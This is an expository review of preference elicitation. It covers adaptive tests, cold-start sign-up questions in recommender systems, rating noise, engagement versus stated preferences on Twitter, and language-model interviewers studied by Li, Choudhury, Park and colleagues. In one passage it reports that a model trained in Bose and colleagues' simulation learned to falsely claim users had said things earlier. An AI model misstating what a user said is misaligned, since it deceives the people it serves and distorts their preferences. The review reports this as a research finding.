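On an adaptive form, unlike a fixed one, a bad answer also affects which questions come next. In the example with eight types, a form that discards four types after the first answer discards the right one for 10 per cent of people, and no later answer can restore it. Bayesian updating avoids this by leaving the four unlikely types a combined 10 per cent chance. If the form asks the same question again and gets the opposite answer, all eight types are equally likely again.

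Even tests that never rule anything out can recover too slowly from early mistakes. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) showed that tests can considerably underestimate able students who make early mistakes, even with 45 questions. In the two-parameter model with $a = 1.5$, a student three points above a question's difficulty has only a 1.1 per cent chance of getting it wrong, while one exactly at that level has a 50 per cent chance. The weaker student is therefore about 45 times as likely to get it wrong, so a single slip is strong evidence of lower ability. The test then offers easier questions, and right answers to those are only weak evidence of high ability.

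One remedy is to cap the chance of a right answer just below 100 per cent, so that the model allows for occasional slips by even the best students. With a cap of 98 per cent, the same mistake counts as only about 17 to 1. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, Rulison and Loken found that such a cap, combined with weaker starting assumptions, reduced the error for able students who had missed the first two questions. The same adjustment would suit a sign-up form, where many people tap the wrong button before they are used to it.

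Repeating important questions is a more direct check. DOSE never repeated a question to the same person, though Chapman and colleagues note that doing so would measure consistency better. Repeating a question is most useful after some time has passed, because people can remember what they said a minute ago. Even then, it catches accidental errors but not misunderstandings of the question.

A model can also be wrong about how people in general make decisions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people making choices like which of two patients should get a kidney, and compared adaptive questions with random ones. In some simulations, the software assumed that people add up weighted features, but the simulated people followed a short series of rules, such as favouring whoever has waited longer unless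 the other patient would gain many more years of life. The software could at best find the weighted sum closest to those rules, and when the mismatch was large, adaptive questions did about as well as random ones.

Keswani and colleagues also simulated people whose preferences changed after a few questions. When the options had few features, a Bayesian version of the adaptive method recovered and overtook random questioning. When there were many features and the change was drastic, adaptive questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse, because the software had chosen them to identify preferences the person no longer had. Random mistakes caused less trouble. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when people wavered between options they valued almost equally. When their underlying priorities shifted from one question to the next, it kept the advantage only if the shifts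 were small.

A wrong model need not ruin the data from adaptive questions. In one of Chapman and colleagues' simulations, DOSE chose questions using the wrong formula for attitudes to risk, and its estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true values, compared with 0.79 using the right one. Researchers can also fit a different model to the same answers afterwards. But the simulation is reassuring only about small errors, because both formulas were smooth curves, much more alike than a weighted sum and a list of rules. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing questions that would still be informative under the worst plausible departure from the assumed model.

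The difficulty and sharpness assigned to each question can also be wrong. Fink, König and Frey (2025) explain in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* that adaptive tests treat these values as known, although they are only estimates from earlier respondents, so the reported standard errors are too small. A computer looking for the most informative questions will also tend to pick those that appeared informative by luck. In the four-country study of quality of life, people with the same quality of life tended to answer seven questions about their surroundings differently depending on their country. The researchers estimated separate values for each country, which they could do only because they had enough respondents in each to notice the differences.

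Designers can look for such failures by asking a few randomly chosen questions, leaving the answers out of the estimate, and checking whether the estimate predicts them. Chapman and colleagues' model got 88 per cent of choices right, but this was a less demanding test because the model had used the same choices to estimate each person's preferences. Random questions would lengthen the form a little, though they would also cover possibilities that the model had wrongly treated as settled, which questions chosen for their expected information gain are least likely to cover.

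## Sign-up questions in recommender systems

Adaptive questionnaires work best when people can answer every question. A film service that asks new users about particular films can't assume they will have an answer, because most people have seen only a tiny fraction of its catalogue.

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or posts to show each user. Many of them use collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's and recommends what those people liked. This doesn't work for someone who has rated nothing, which is called a cold start. Koren, Lempel and Golbandi (2013) point out in *Bootstrapping recommender system and method*, a patent assigned to Yahoo, that new users often judge a service by their first few experiences.

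Recommender systems usually ask new users to rate a few items or pick some topics before they begin. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes how YouTube Music asks about artists. The paper's model represents artists and songs in the same space of tastes, so a user's answer about an artist also changes the predictions for songs. But the questions delay the music, and users can abandon them at any point.

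### Popular films and divisive films

*Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) gives two examples of questions that aren't worth asking. A food service learns little from asking whether someone likes vanilla ice cream, because most people do. A travel service learns little from asking about Burkina Faso, because most people haven't been there.

So a question is valuable only if the user is likely to have an opinion and opinions differ. Rashid and colleagues combine the two by multiplying a film's popularity, as an estimate of the chance that the user can rate it, by the entropy of its ratings. The result is a rough version of expected information gain. Here is how it works for three imaginary films:

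| Film | Have seen it | Liked it, of those who saw it | Bits per answer | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hit that nearly everyone likes | 80% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| A well-known film that divides people | 50% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| An obscure film that splits people evenly | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The obscure film is by far the worst question, even though its answers are the most informative, because few users have seen it. When Rashid and colleagues piloted a sign-up process that chose films by entropy alone, two users each had to look through several hundred films before finding ten they could rate.

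Entropy has other weaknesses. A film with only two ratings, one star and five stars, has high entropy by chance. People may also disagree about a film for reasons unrelated to their taste in other films, in which case even a clear answer does little to predict what else they will like.

### The MovieLens experiments

Rashid and colleagues tested several strategies on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They first simulated sign-up with old data from 7,335 users who had each rated at least 200 films. They hid each user's ratings, "showed" the user between 30 and 90 films, and revealed the ratings for any of those the user had rated. They then used the revealed ratings to predict the user's other ratings.

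Choosing films by popularity times entropy gave the smallest average error for a given number of films shown, and popularity alone did almost as well. The two strategies chose nearly the same films, because the most popular films have so many more ratings than the rest that popularity dominates the product.

Another strategy used the first film a user rated to pick others that people who had rated that film also tended to have rated. It was easily the best at finding films users had seen, but the 57 ratings it collected led to about the same error as eight ratings of random films. Rashid and colleagues suggest that it kept showing similar films. A Star Trek fan would rate one Star Trek film after another, though the system could have predicted most of those ratings from the first.

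The researchers then tried three strategies on real newcomers, who saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. This time the researchers used the logarithm of popularity, to give entropy more influence. People who declined to take part got the site's existing method, which showed mostly random films.

| Strategy | Average pages needed | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 1.9 | 10 of 91 |
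| Films similar to those already rated | 2.3 | 10 of 92 |
| Log popularity times entropy | 4.0 | 13 of 92 |
| Existing method | 7.0 | 16 of 76 |

The averages exclude people who gave up, which probably makes the slower methods look better than they are. The last row is a weaker comparison than the others because its users had chosen not to join the experiment.

Rashid and colleagues conclude that combining popularity with entropy requires more effort from users and gives them more accurate predictions. But the logarithmic version took users four pages, and only the ordinary version had been tested for accuracy. The researchers couldn't measure prediction error in the live trial because they had no good basis for calculating it so soon after sign-up. The trial is good evidence that asking about popular films makes sign-up quick, but it doesn't show whether the two extra pages improve recommendations.

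MovieLens later asked newcomers to rate 15 films. *Onboarding new users in recommender systems*, a post by GroupLens, the research group behind the site, reports that this usually took over five minutes and that some people left before reaching the home page. GroupLens replaced this step with a choice between groups of films, each illustrated by three titles and three descriptive tags. The system then gives a newcomer the typical ratings of experienced users who prefer the same group.

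Picking groups of films took less than half as long as rating films individually, and users found their first recommendations more useful, but the predictions were slightly less accurate. GroupLens explains that picking a group doesn't reveal whether someone rates generously or harshly. That error matters less for recommendations, because overestimating all of a harsh rater's scores by half a star doesn't change the order of the films.

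### Decision-tree interviews

Koren and colleagues choose each film by how well people's answers about it help predict the ratings of all the others, which avoids the main weakness of entropy. A computer prepares the whole interview in advance from existing users' ratings. It might count four or five stars as "like", three or fewer as "dislike", and a missing rating as "unknown".

For every film that could be the first question, the computer divides the existing users into those three groups. It uses each group's average rating for a film as the prediction for everyone in that group, then adds up the squared errors across all films and groups. The film with the smallest total becomes the first question. The computer then repeats the search within each group, so people who like the first film get a different second question from those who dislike it or don't know it. In the patent's example,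 the interview opens with *The Royal Tenenbaums*, and people who like it are asked about *Armageddon* next.

Each answer moves the new user down the tree to a smaller group of existing users, and the service recommends what the final group rated highly. A branch ends after six or seven questions, or sooner if another question wouldn't reduce the error or the group has too few ratings left. Someone who quits early gets recommendations from the group they have reached.

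Small groups produce unreliable averages, so the method pulls each one towards the prediction for the larger group that it came from. If $n$ people in the group have rated a film, their average is $\bar r$ and the larger group's prediction is $\hat r_p$, the new prediction is

$$\hat r = \frac{n\bar r + 200\,\hat r_p}{n + 200}$$

With 50 ratings averaging 4.5 and a larger group at 3.5, the prediction is only 3.7. With 1,800 ratings it would be 4.4.

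The most accurate predictions don't make the best recommendations, because they favour safe films that nearly everyone likes. Koren and colleagues therefore subtract 0.8 times a film's overall average rating from the group's rating before ranking it. A film that the group rates at 4.6 and all users rate at 4.5 on average scores 1.0, while one that the group rates at 4.2 and all users rate at 3.2 scores 1.64 and ranks higher. They report that this gives users a better experience.

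*Learning Multiple-Question Decision Trees for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2013) reports that, at each question in the trees, more than 80 per cent of users often end up in the "unknown" branch. At 80 per cent, about half of all users would get through the first three questions without expressing an opinion ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). An "unknown" answer is nearly worthless. When Koren and colleagues combine several trees, they give it a weight of just 0.02, compared with 5 for a "like" and 1 for a "dislike".

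One solution is to show several films at once. Koren and colleagues ran up to five trees side by side and combined their predictions. On one set of ratings, this reduced the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, from 0.9725 to 0.9656. Using more than 30 trees would only have reduced it to about 0.9617. Sun and colleagues instead built a single tree with up to four films per screen, and found that it predicted better than either four separate trees or a tree that shows one film at a time.

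When timed, 76 real users took 10.4 seconds on average to answer a screen with four films and 4.4 seconds for a screen with one, so showing four films together is quicker than showing them one at a time. Asking for a star rating instead of "like" or "dislike" added around three seconds per screen.

The accuracy figures come from old ratings used as answers, as in the first MovieLens experiment, and not from those 76 people. A film without a rating counted as unknown. Real newcomers will have seen plenty of films that they never rated, and may answer more carelessly than people who rate films as a hobby. The differences between methods are also small. On the MovieLens data, every method had an error of between about 0.91 and 0.93 stars from the first screen to the last.

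### Inconsistent ratings and the limit on accuracy

All these error figures are calculated as if people's ratings were exact, but people don't always give the same film the same rating twice. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early film recommender run by email. The researchers asked 100 users to rate the same list of films again six weeks after they first rated it. Of the 22 who replied, three had evidently sent copies of their original ratings. For the other 19, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.83.

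Random errors limit how well predictions can match ratings, just as they limit the match between answers and choices. If the errors in the two rounds are independent and equally large, 83 per cent of the variation in ratings comes from settled opinions and the rest from errors. Even perfect predictions of everyone's settled opinions would then have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.83}$, or 0.91, with their ratings. This limit is higher than the retest correlation of 0.83 because both ratings in the retest contain errors, whereas a perfect prediction contains none. Averaging two ratings from each person would raise the limit to about 0.95, but users would probably not want to answer the sign-up questions twice.

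Hill and colleagues' system's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with ratings they had held back, compared with 0.22 for two well-known film critics, but this was still well short of the limit. The decision trees probably had room to improve too. If five-star ratings are as reliable as the ones in this experiment and have a standard deviation of 1.1 stars, their random errors would be about 0.45 stars, which would account for only about a fifth of the squared error in Koren and colleagues' predictions.

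The figure of 0.83 is uncertain. It comes from 19 volunteers who may have remembered some of their earlier ratings, which would make them look too consistent, or changed their minds about some films, which would do the opposite. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver later studied this noise in its own right in *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009), and some researchers now call the limit it places on prediction accuracy a "magic barrier". A system that seems to beat this limit has probably learned the quirks of one particular set of ratings.

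### When behaviour takes over

Once somebody starts watching or listening, the service can learn from that too. A simple way to combine the two is to count the starting profile as a fixed number of observations. Koren and colleagues do something similar to estimate how generously a user rates. They count the average for all users as seven ratings, so the user's own ratings make up half of the estimate after seven ratings and 81 per cent after 30.

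Clicks may become as useful as sign-up answers even sooner. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, two informative choices were about as useful as a person's written instructions. But those were deliberate choices between simple options, while a click can result from boredom or a misleading headline, so it would probably take quite a few clicks to learn as much.

Giving answers a fixed weight relative to clicks also fails when people's interests change. Someone who has just taken up pottery may say so before ever watching a video about it, and a system that requires supporting activity will ignore that answer. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that adds an inferred interest only if enough of the user's past activity supports it, but accepts a declared interest without any such history. Users can also review the inferred interests. Someone who watched ten videos about back pain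 may not want to see another, and their viewing history alone won't reveal this.

According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people now deliberately change their behaviour to influence their recommendations. A user might scroll quickly past a gossip video they would have enjoyed because they don't want a feed full of gossip. If the system treats the skip as a lack of interest, it misjudges the user's tastes but still gives them the feed they want.

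### What Twitter users wanted to see

On social media, what people engage with can differ from what they say they want. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on a tweet. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well this served 806 American users. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants viewed all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

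Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets were rated 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's and expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Judged by time spent, however, the algorithm was an improvement, since Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

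The chronological feed also reflects a kind of upfront answer, because users had chosen which accounts to follow. These choices did almost as well as predictions from a detailed record of behaviour. But they partly depend on the algorithm, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. People were bound to prefer this feed because their own ratings had selected it, so its other effects are more informative. Its tweets left readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement-based feed. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side and fewer were hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as in the engagement-based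 feed.

When asked, people choose tweets that favor their own political side, but not angry ones. Whether a platform should follow their preference for their own side is a political question as well as a question about what users want. A compromise may be possible, because when Milli and colleagues ranked less hostile tweets higher among those a person had rated equally, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

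The results are a good argument against relying on engagement alone, but they support sign-up questions only indirectly. Participants were judging particular tweets they had just read, which is easier than saying in advance how much politics they want. The experiment also captured only one point in time, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the algorithm had picked about half the tweets available for the third feed.

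### Practising on simulated users

Some developers now use language models to prepare for new users before they arrive. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to assistants that offer reminders and suggestions without being asked. A cold start is especially risky for these assistants because people may turn the feature off after badly timed interruptions.

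Xuan and colleagues had a language model simulate 1,000 people, each going through a week of daily activities and reacting to an assistant. They sorted the preferences expressed into five categories, including when to interrupt, how much to do without permission and how much detail to give. An assistant trained on this material learns broadly how people differ, then adjusts to its user through simple feedback.

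In tests on simulated people, this made the assistant better at deciding when to speak up than an untrained version. Xuan and colleagues also ran a study with 34 real participants, who more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses. Their satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions, though some of the increase may have come from getting used to the assistant.

The human study is small, but it matters more than the simulated one. Success with simulated people shows that an assistant can learn preferences a language model made up, which real users may not share. YouTube Music's developers also use simulated users, to compare ways of choosing sign-up questions with fewer experiments on real customers. Rashid and colleagues replayed old ratings for much the same reason, but those ratings came from people who had seen the films.

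## Language models that interview people about their preferences and moral views

A language model can make up a new question after each answer, while a sign-up form can ask only the questions its designers wrote. People can also reply to the model in their own words, so an interview can cover matters that the designers never thought of. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* and tested it with human participants.

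One of their examples is a reader who enjoys articles about tennis. They might follow the professional circuit or want a better serve, and a few articles they liked in the past may not show which. They may not think to mention it either, but a single question would make it clear.

### Effort against accuracy

An interviewer should learn what someone wants without wearing them out. Li and colleagues express this as a quantity to minimise:

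$$\alpha\, C + \beta\, A$$

Here $C$ is the effort required of the person, such as minutes spent or words typed, and $A$ is how far the model's predictions differ from the judgements the person would make. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each matters. Suppose the model is wrong in 26 per cent of cases after a one-minute note and 20 per cent after a five-minute interview. If avoiding one percentage point of error is worth a minute of the person's time, the interview has the lower total, 25 against 27. If a point is worth only half a minute, the note has the lower total, 14 against 15.

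Li and colleagues gave everyone the same five minutes, so they didn't have to choose the weights. They tried three types of question. In the first, the model invented an example, such as an article with a title and a short description, and asked whether the person would read it. The others were yes-or-no questions ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?") and open questions, such as what hobbies someone has and why they enjoy them. People could answer every question at any length. The researchers used GPT-4 as the interviewer, without special training, and told it to ask the most informative question it could, given the conversation so far.

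### Five minutes with GPT-4

The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles they would read, which strings of text look like proper email addresses, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Each combination of topic and method had 19 to 31 people. After the interview, participants judged new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each. Other participants spent up to five minutes writing about their preferences instead of being interviewed. For the article topic, two more groups just said whether they were interested in each of a series of real articles.

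The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much this score improved from before GPT-4 knew anything about the person, both at the end and over the whole five minutes. The second measure is higher when GPT-4 learns quickly.

Interviews beat self-written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons on the final score and 7 of 10 on the time-based one. (Three types of interview on three subjects make nine comparisons, and Li and colleagues don't explain the tenth.) Yes-or-no questions did better than the descriptions on every subject, but the advantage was not statistically significant for stealing bread. On moral views, then, the experiment shows that an interview is better than knowing nothing about the person, but not that it is better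 than a paragraph they write themselves. On email addresses, only the invented examples did significantly better than no information.

The score also rewards overconfidence. If a person says yes to 70 per cent of cases of one kind, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while one that always gives yes a probability of 1 scores 0.70. An interview could therefore raise the score by making GPT-4 more confident, even if it added no new information. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure that depends only on whether the model ranks the cases people accept above those they reject. Interviews still generally did better, but the gains were smaller and more variable.

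Effort is a stronger argument for interviews. People found them no more demanding than writing a description, and usually found it easier to answer yes-or-no questions or judge examples. People who wrote descriptions also overestimated how well the descriptions covered their preferences. For articles, their average rating of that coverage fell from 5.3 out of 7 to 3.9 after they saw the test cases. For stealing bread, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

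### A rule about email addresses

One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu" a few minutes later. Without that rule, GPT-4 would probably have guessed that the participant would accept a university address. For email addresses, participants' own descriptions of what they wanted made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no description, though the difference may be noise.

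Li and colleagues take this as a sign that users may not clearly and completely understand their own preferences, especially on technical matters. A more charitable reading is that the participant listed the endings that came to mind and GPT-4 treated the list as complete. Either way, people tend to write a general rule with typical cases in mind, and the rule then covers cases they never considered. A question about a .edu address would have exposed the problem, which may be why invented examples worked best for email addresses.

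Questions about concrete cases also have a weakness, because a yes doesn't show why the person found the case acceptable. In the transcripts, some participants explained their reasons when they had room to. Asked about stealing from a large corporation to feed their family, one said they probably wouldn't have a problem with it, but would if the aim was to get back at the corporation. Another rejected taking bread from a closed shop when you could afford to pay, because of the damage to the shop. Both reasons help predict judgments about other cases, but a checkbox wouldn't have recorded them.

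The experiment counted the later judgement as correct whenever it clashed with the rule. That seems fair for email addresses, but less obviously so for morals. Someone who says stealing is always wrong and then excuses a hungry parent who steals might, on reflection, stand by either answer. An interviewer that detected the clash could point it out and ask which answer the person stands by.

### Whether the interview changes people's views

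Questions can also give people new ideas. Participants said the interviews raised more new considerations about stealing and email addresses than about articles. To see whether this had shifted their judgements, Li and colleagues compared the share of interviewed people who said yes to each test case with the share among those who had written descriptions. The shares were similar, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's judgements.

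This check could easily have missed a change in people's views caused by the interview. For each subject, it compared 58 to 92 people who had been interviewed with at most 30 other people who had not, so chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 percentage points on a single case. Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out. Writing a description might change people's views too, and there was no group that neither wrote one nor was interviewed.

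Participants judged the test cases minutes after their interview, so the results can't show whether they would give the same judgements a week later. They could also look back at the interview while judging. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition where it conflicted with what they had said in the interview, but couldn't verify that they did. Some of GPT-4's success may therefore reflect people's wish to be consistent with what they had just said.

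*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment with a better comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned 300 Americans to judge moral dilemmas either alone or after talking to one of two models programmed with a moral outlook. As the title indicates, the models influenced people. A model that promotes a position probably has more influence than one that only asks questions, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an interviewer is neutral.

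### Moral judgements that vary from day to day

Even without an interviewer, people don't always judge the same case the same way. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

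When people answered the same comparison repeatedly, on average 6 to 20 per cent of their answers differed from their own usual answer, depending on the comparison. On the least stable comparisons, even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be wrong about a fifth of the time.

People changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and much more often when the features were evenly split. They also changed them more often if they took more features into account. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are therefore not just random noise. But people with fixed values would show much the same pattern if their choices included random errors. In the standard formula for such choices, which adaptive questionnaires also use, someone picks the worse option 5 per cent of the time when it is worse by three units and 38 per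 cent of the time when it is worse by half a unit.

Some participants seem to have changed how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). About half of the participants tended to rely increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, which is one of the better arguments for asking people questions at all.

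The reasons people give may be inaccurate too. The participants who finished all five sessions scored and ranked the eight features by how much each had influenced them. Compared with the weights that Keswani and colleagues inferred from the choices, the scores were furthest off for the people whose answers were most consistent. They relied on few features but reported that more mattered. However, the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and the rankings showed no significant difference. Such comparisons between groups are also weak evidence of how accurate self-reports are overall. The correlations that Morris and colleagues found are a better guide to that.

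### Calculating which question to ask

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which question would be most informative. Several later systems instead calculate how informative each question would be, using expected information gain. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, GPT-4 first lists ten features of news articles, such as whether they discuss science. A statistical model keeps a running estimate of how much the reader cares about each feature and selects the most informative choice between two kinds of article, which GPT-4 puts into words. The researchers tested this system in 2024 with about 40 real people per method. It predicted choices between *New York Times* articles better than GPT-4 did when GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions. When GPT-4 made the predictions, though, open questions worked far better than choices between two options.

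Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but the rankings predicted their choices poorly. One problem is that a ranking doesn't show how much more one thing matters than another. Suppose a reader values science at 10, health at 2 and travel at 1. If a system converts the ranking into scores of 3, 2 and 1, an article about health and travel ties with one about science, even though the reader would much prefer the science article.

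Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do without a fixed list of features. Their language model generates a variety of guesses about what the user wants, discards those that conflict with the answers so far, and proposes several questions. For each question, it predicts how a user who fits each of the $N$ remaining guesses would answer. If $p_n$ is the set of probabilities for the answers under guess $n$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all the guesses, the expected information gain is

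$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)$$

where $H$ is entropy. The second term removes questions that are merely unpredictable. It is hard to guess which ice cream a film fan likes, so the first term is large. But it is just as hard when you know their taste in films, so the second term is equally large and the question is worth nothing.

In the game of 20 Questions, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling a model to ask informative questions. GPT-4o went from identifying 45 per cent of celebrities to 86 per cent. When Choudhury and colleagues left out the step that discards conflicting guesses, GPT-4o identified 52 per cent, because models often fail to take earlier answers into account. The method helped less when models recommended films to simulated users after asking five questions.

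Discarding guesses that conflict with an answer is riskier when guessing preferences than when guessing celebrities. Someone who would also accept .edu might say that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk. A strict system would then discard every guess that allowed .edu, including the right one. Choudhury and colleagues' method has a threshold for how improbable an answer must be before it counts as a conflict, and that threshold would probably need to be lenient for real people.

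### Practice on simulated users

Leading models are not reliably good at interviewing people about their preferences without help. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 of them on problems where users differ in how they want an answer explained. In 29 per cent of cases, the model's personalised answer fit the user worse than a generic one.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from the same collection. Its system learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to go together, such as a liking for detailed explanations and for worked examples, so it can predict preferences it never asked about. After five questions, the system's answers scored 80.8 per cent for fit with the user's preferences, compared with 68.5 per cent for a language model trained by trial and error to ask good questions. When two users answered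 a question differently, the trained model changed its next question at most 28 per cent of the time, compared with 39 to 62 per cent for the Bayesian system.

These users were all simulated, and simulated users can be too obliging. When Bose and colleagues tried users who elaborated on their answers, the trained model learned to claim that the user had said things earlier that they hadn't. The simulated user accepted these claims, though a real person would probably have objected.

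Much of the other recent work also relies on simulated people. *TO-GATE* (2025) uses conversations generated by GPT-4 to train models to ask better questions, and acknowledges that real people may respond differently. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari and Jabarian (2026) report that Bayesian questioning improved investment recommendations for simulated investors. Li and colleagues had checked how far such tests can be trusted by running their experiment on both real and simulated people. The simulations were a reasonable guide to which methods worked best for articles and email addresses, but not for moral views.

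### Two-hour interviews with real people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test on real people. Park and colleagues have since updated it with a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. Claude then used the transcripts to predict the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Park and colleagues left out survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

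| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The interviews helped a good deal, but no more than a conventional questionnaire. Using both worked better than using either alone, so each seems to have captured something the other missed. The interviews may not need to last a full two hours, since Claude still got 67.1 per cent right with a random fifth of the transcript. However, that fifth probably touches on more topics than a 24-minute interview would.

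The highest accuracy a model could reach on yes-or-no questions is probably between 79.5 and about 88 per cent, so there is still room for improvement. If everyone has the same small chance of answering any question differently from usual, a model that knew their usual answers would be right about 88 per cent of the time. If people instead always answer most questions the same way and choose at random on the rest, it could be right no more than 79.5 per cent of the time.

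It is hard to say how much of the progress since 2023 is due to better models, because Park and colleagues' interviews were over 20 times as long as Li and colleagues' and used different questions and scoring. A direct answer would require repeating the five-minute interviews with a current model. A better model also can't make up for questions that nobody asked. Park and colleagues estimate that interviewees stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four. The interviews gave Claude little basis for answering the remaining half.

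The interviews did not improve Claude's predictions of people's behavior in five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with only demographic details. Guessing the average choice would have done equally well. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. This fits a wider pattern in which what people say predicts what else they say better than it predicts what they do when money is at stake. But the failure is partly due to the model, which predicted that people would try to maximize their earnings more than they did, even when it was given 6,500 words about their lives.

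## Stated priorities for AI responses compared with people's ratings

Many AI assistants let users describe what they want on a settings page, usually in broad terms such as "accurate" or "friendly". To test whether people prefer responses with the qualities they describe, researchers need descriptions and ratings from the same people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both from 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

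Participants first used sliders to rate how strongly they agreed that it is important for an AI model to have qualities such as being factual, safe or creative. They also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. Most then held about six conversations, some on any topic they liked and others about their values or something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Afterwards, participants scored their favourite answer on the same qualities and rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

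The sliders have the same weakness as the goal ratings from frail patients in south London, because people rated nearly everything as important. Helpfulness, factuality and good writing averaged close to 90 out of 100. People disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect the user's own values, which averaged 54. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the sliders and the reasons people later gave for their choices, and suspected that the topics, the models or the task design might be partly responsible.

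### Three measures of the same quality

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test whether people reward the qualities they prioritise. Their analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses. They compared only responses to the same message, so an easy question or a generous rater couldn't affect the result. They also measured each slider relative to the same person's other sliders, since someone who sets every slider to 95 hasn't stated a priority.

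In their model, the credit a person gives for a quality can depend on how highly that person ranks it:

$$\text{change in rating} = (\beta + \gamma S)\,x$$

Here $x$ is how much more of the quality a response has than the others, and $S$ is how far the person ranks that quality above their own average, both in standard deviations. The coefficient $\beta$ is the credit that someone with an average priority gives the quality. If $\gamma$ is zero, people who say they care about factuality reward it no more than anyone else does.

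The difficulty is $x$, because nobody had checked the facts in all those responses. Chen and colleagues tried three substitutes for each of seven qualities. The table shows how they measured factuality and the average $\gamma$ for all seven qualities:

| Measure | How it works for factuality | Average $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
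| Weighted text features | Combines twelve features of the text, weighted by how well they predict whether people find a response factual | 0.33 |
| Model profile | Averages how factual other participants found the responses of the model that wrote it | 0.85 |

These figures come from analyzing all three measures together. Tested separately, the measures gave 0.08, 0.42 and 0.93. A researcher who used only the text proxies would therefore have concluded that people don't reward what they say they value, the opposite of what the model profiles alone suggest.

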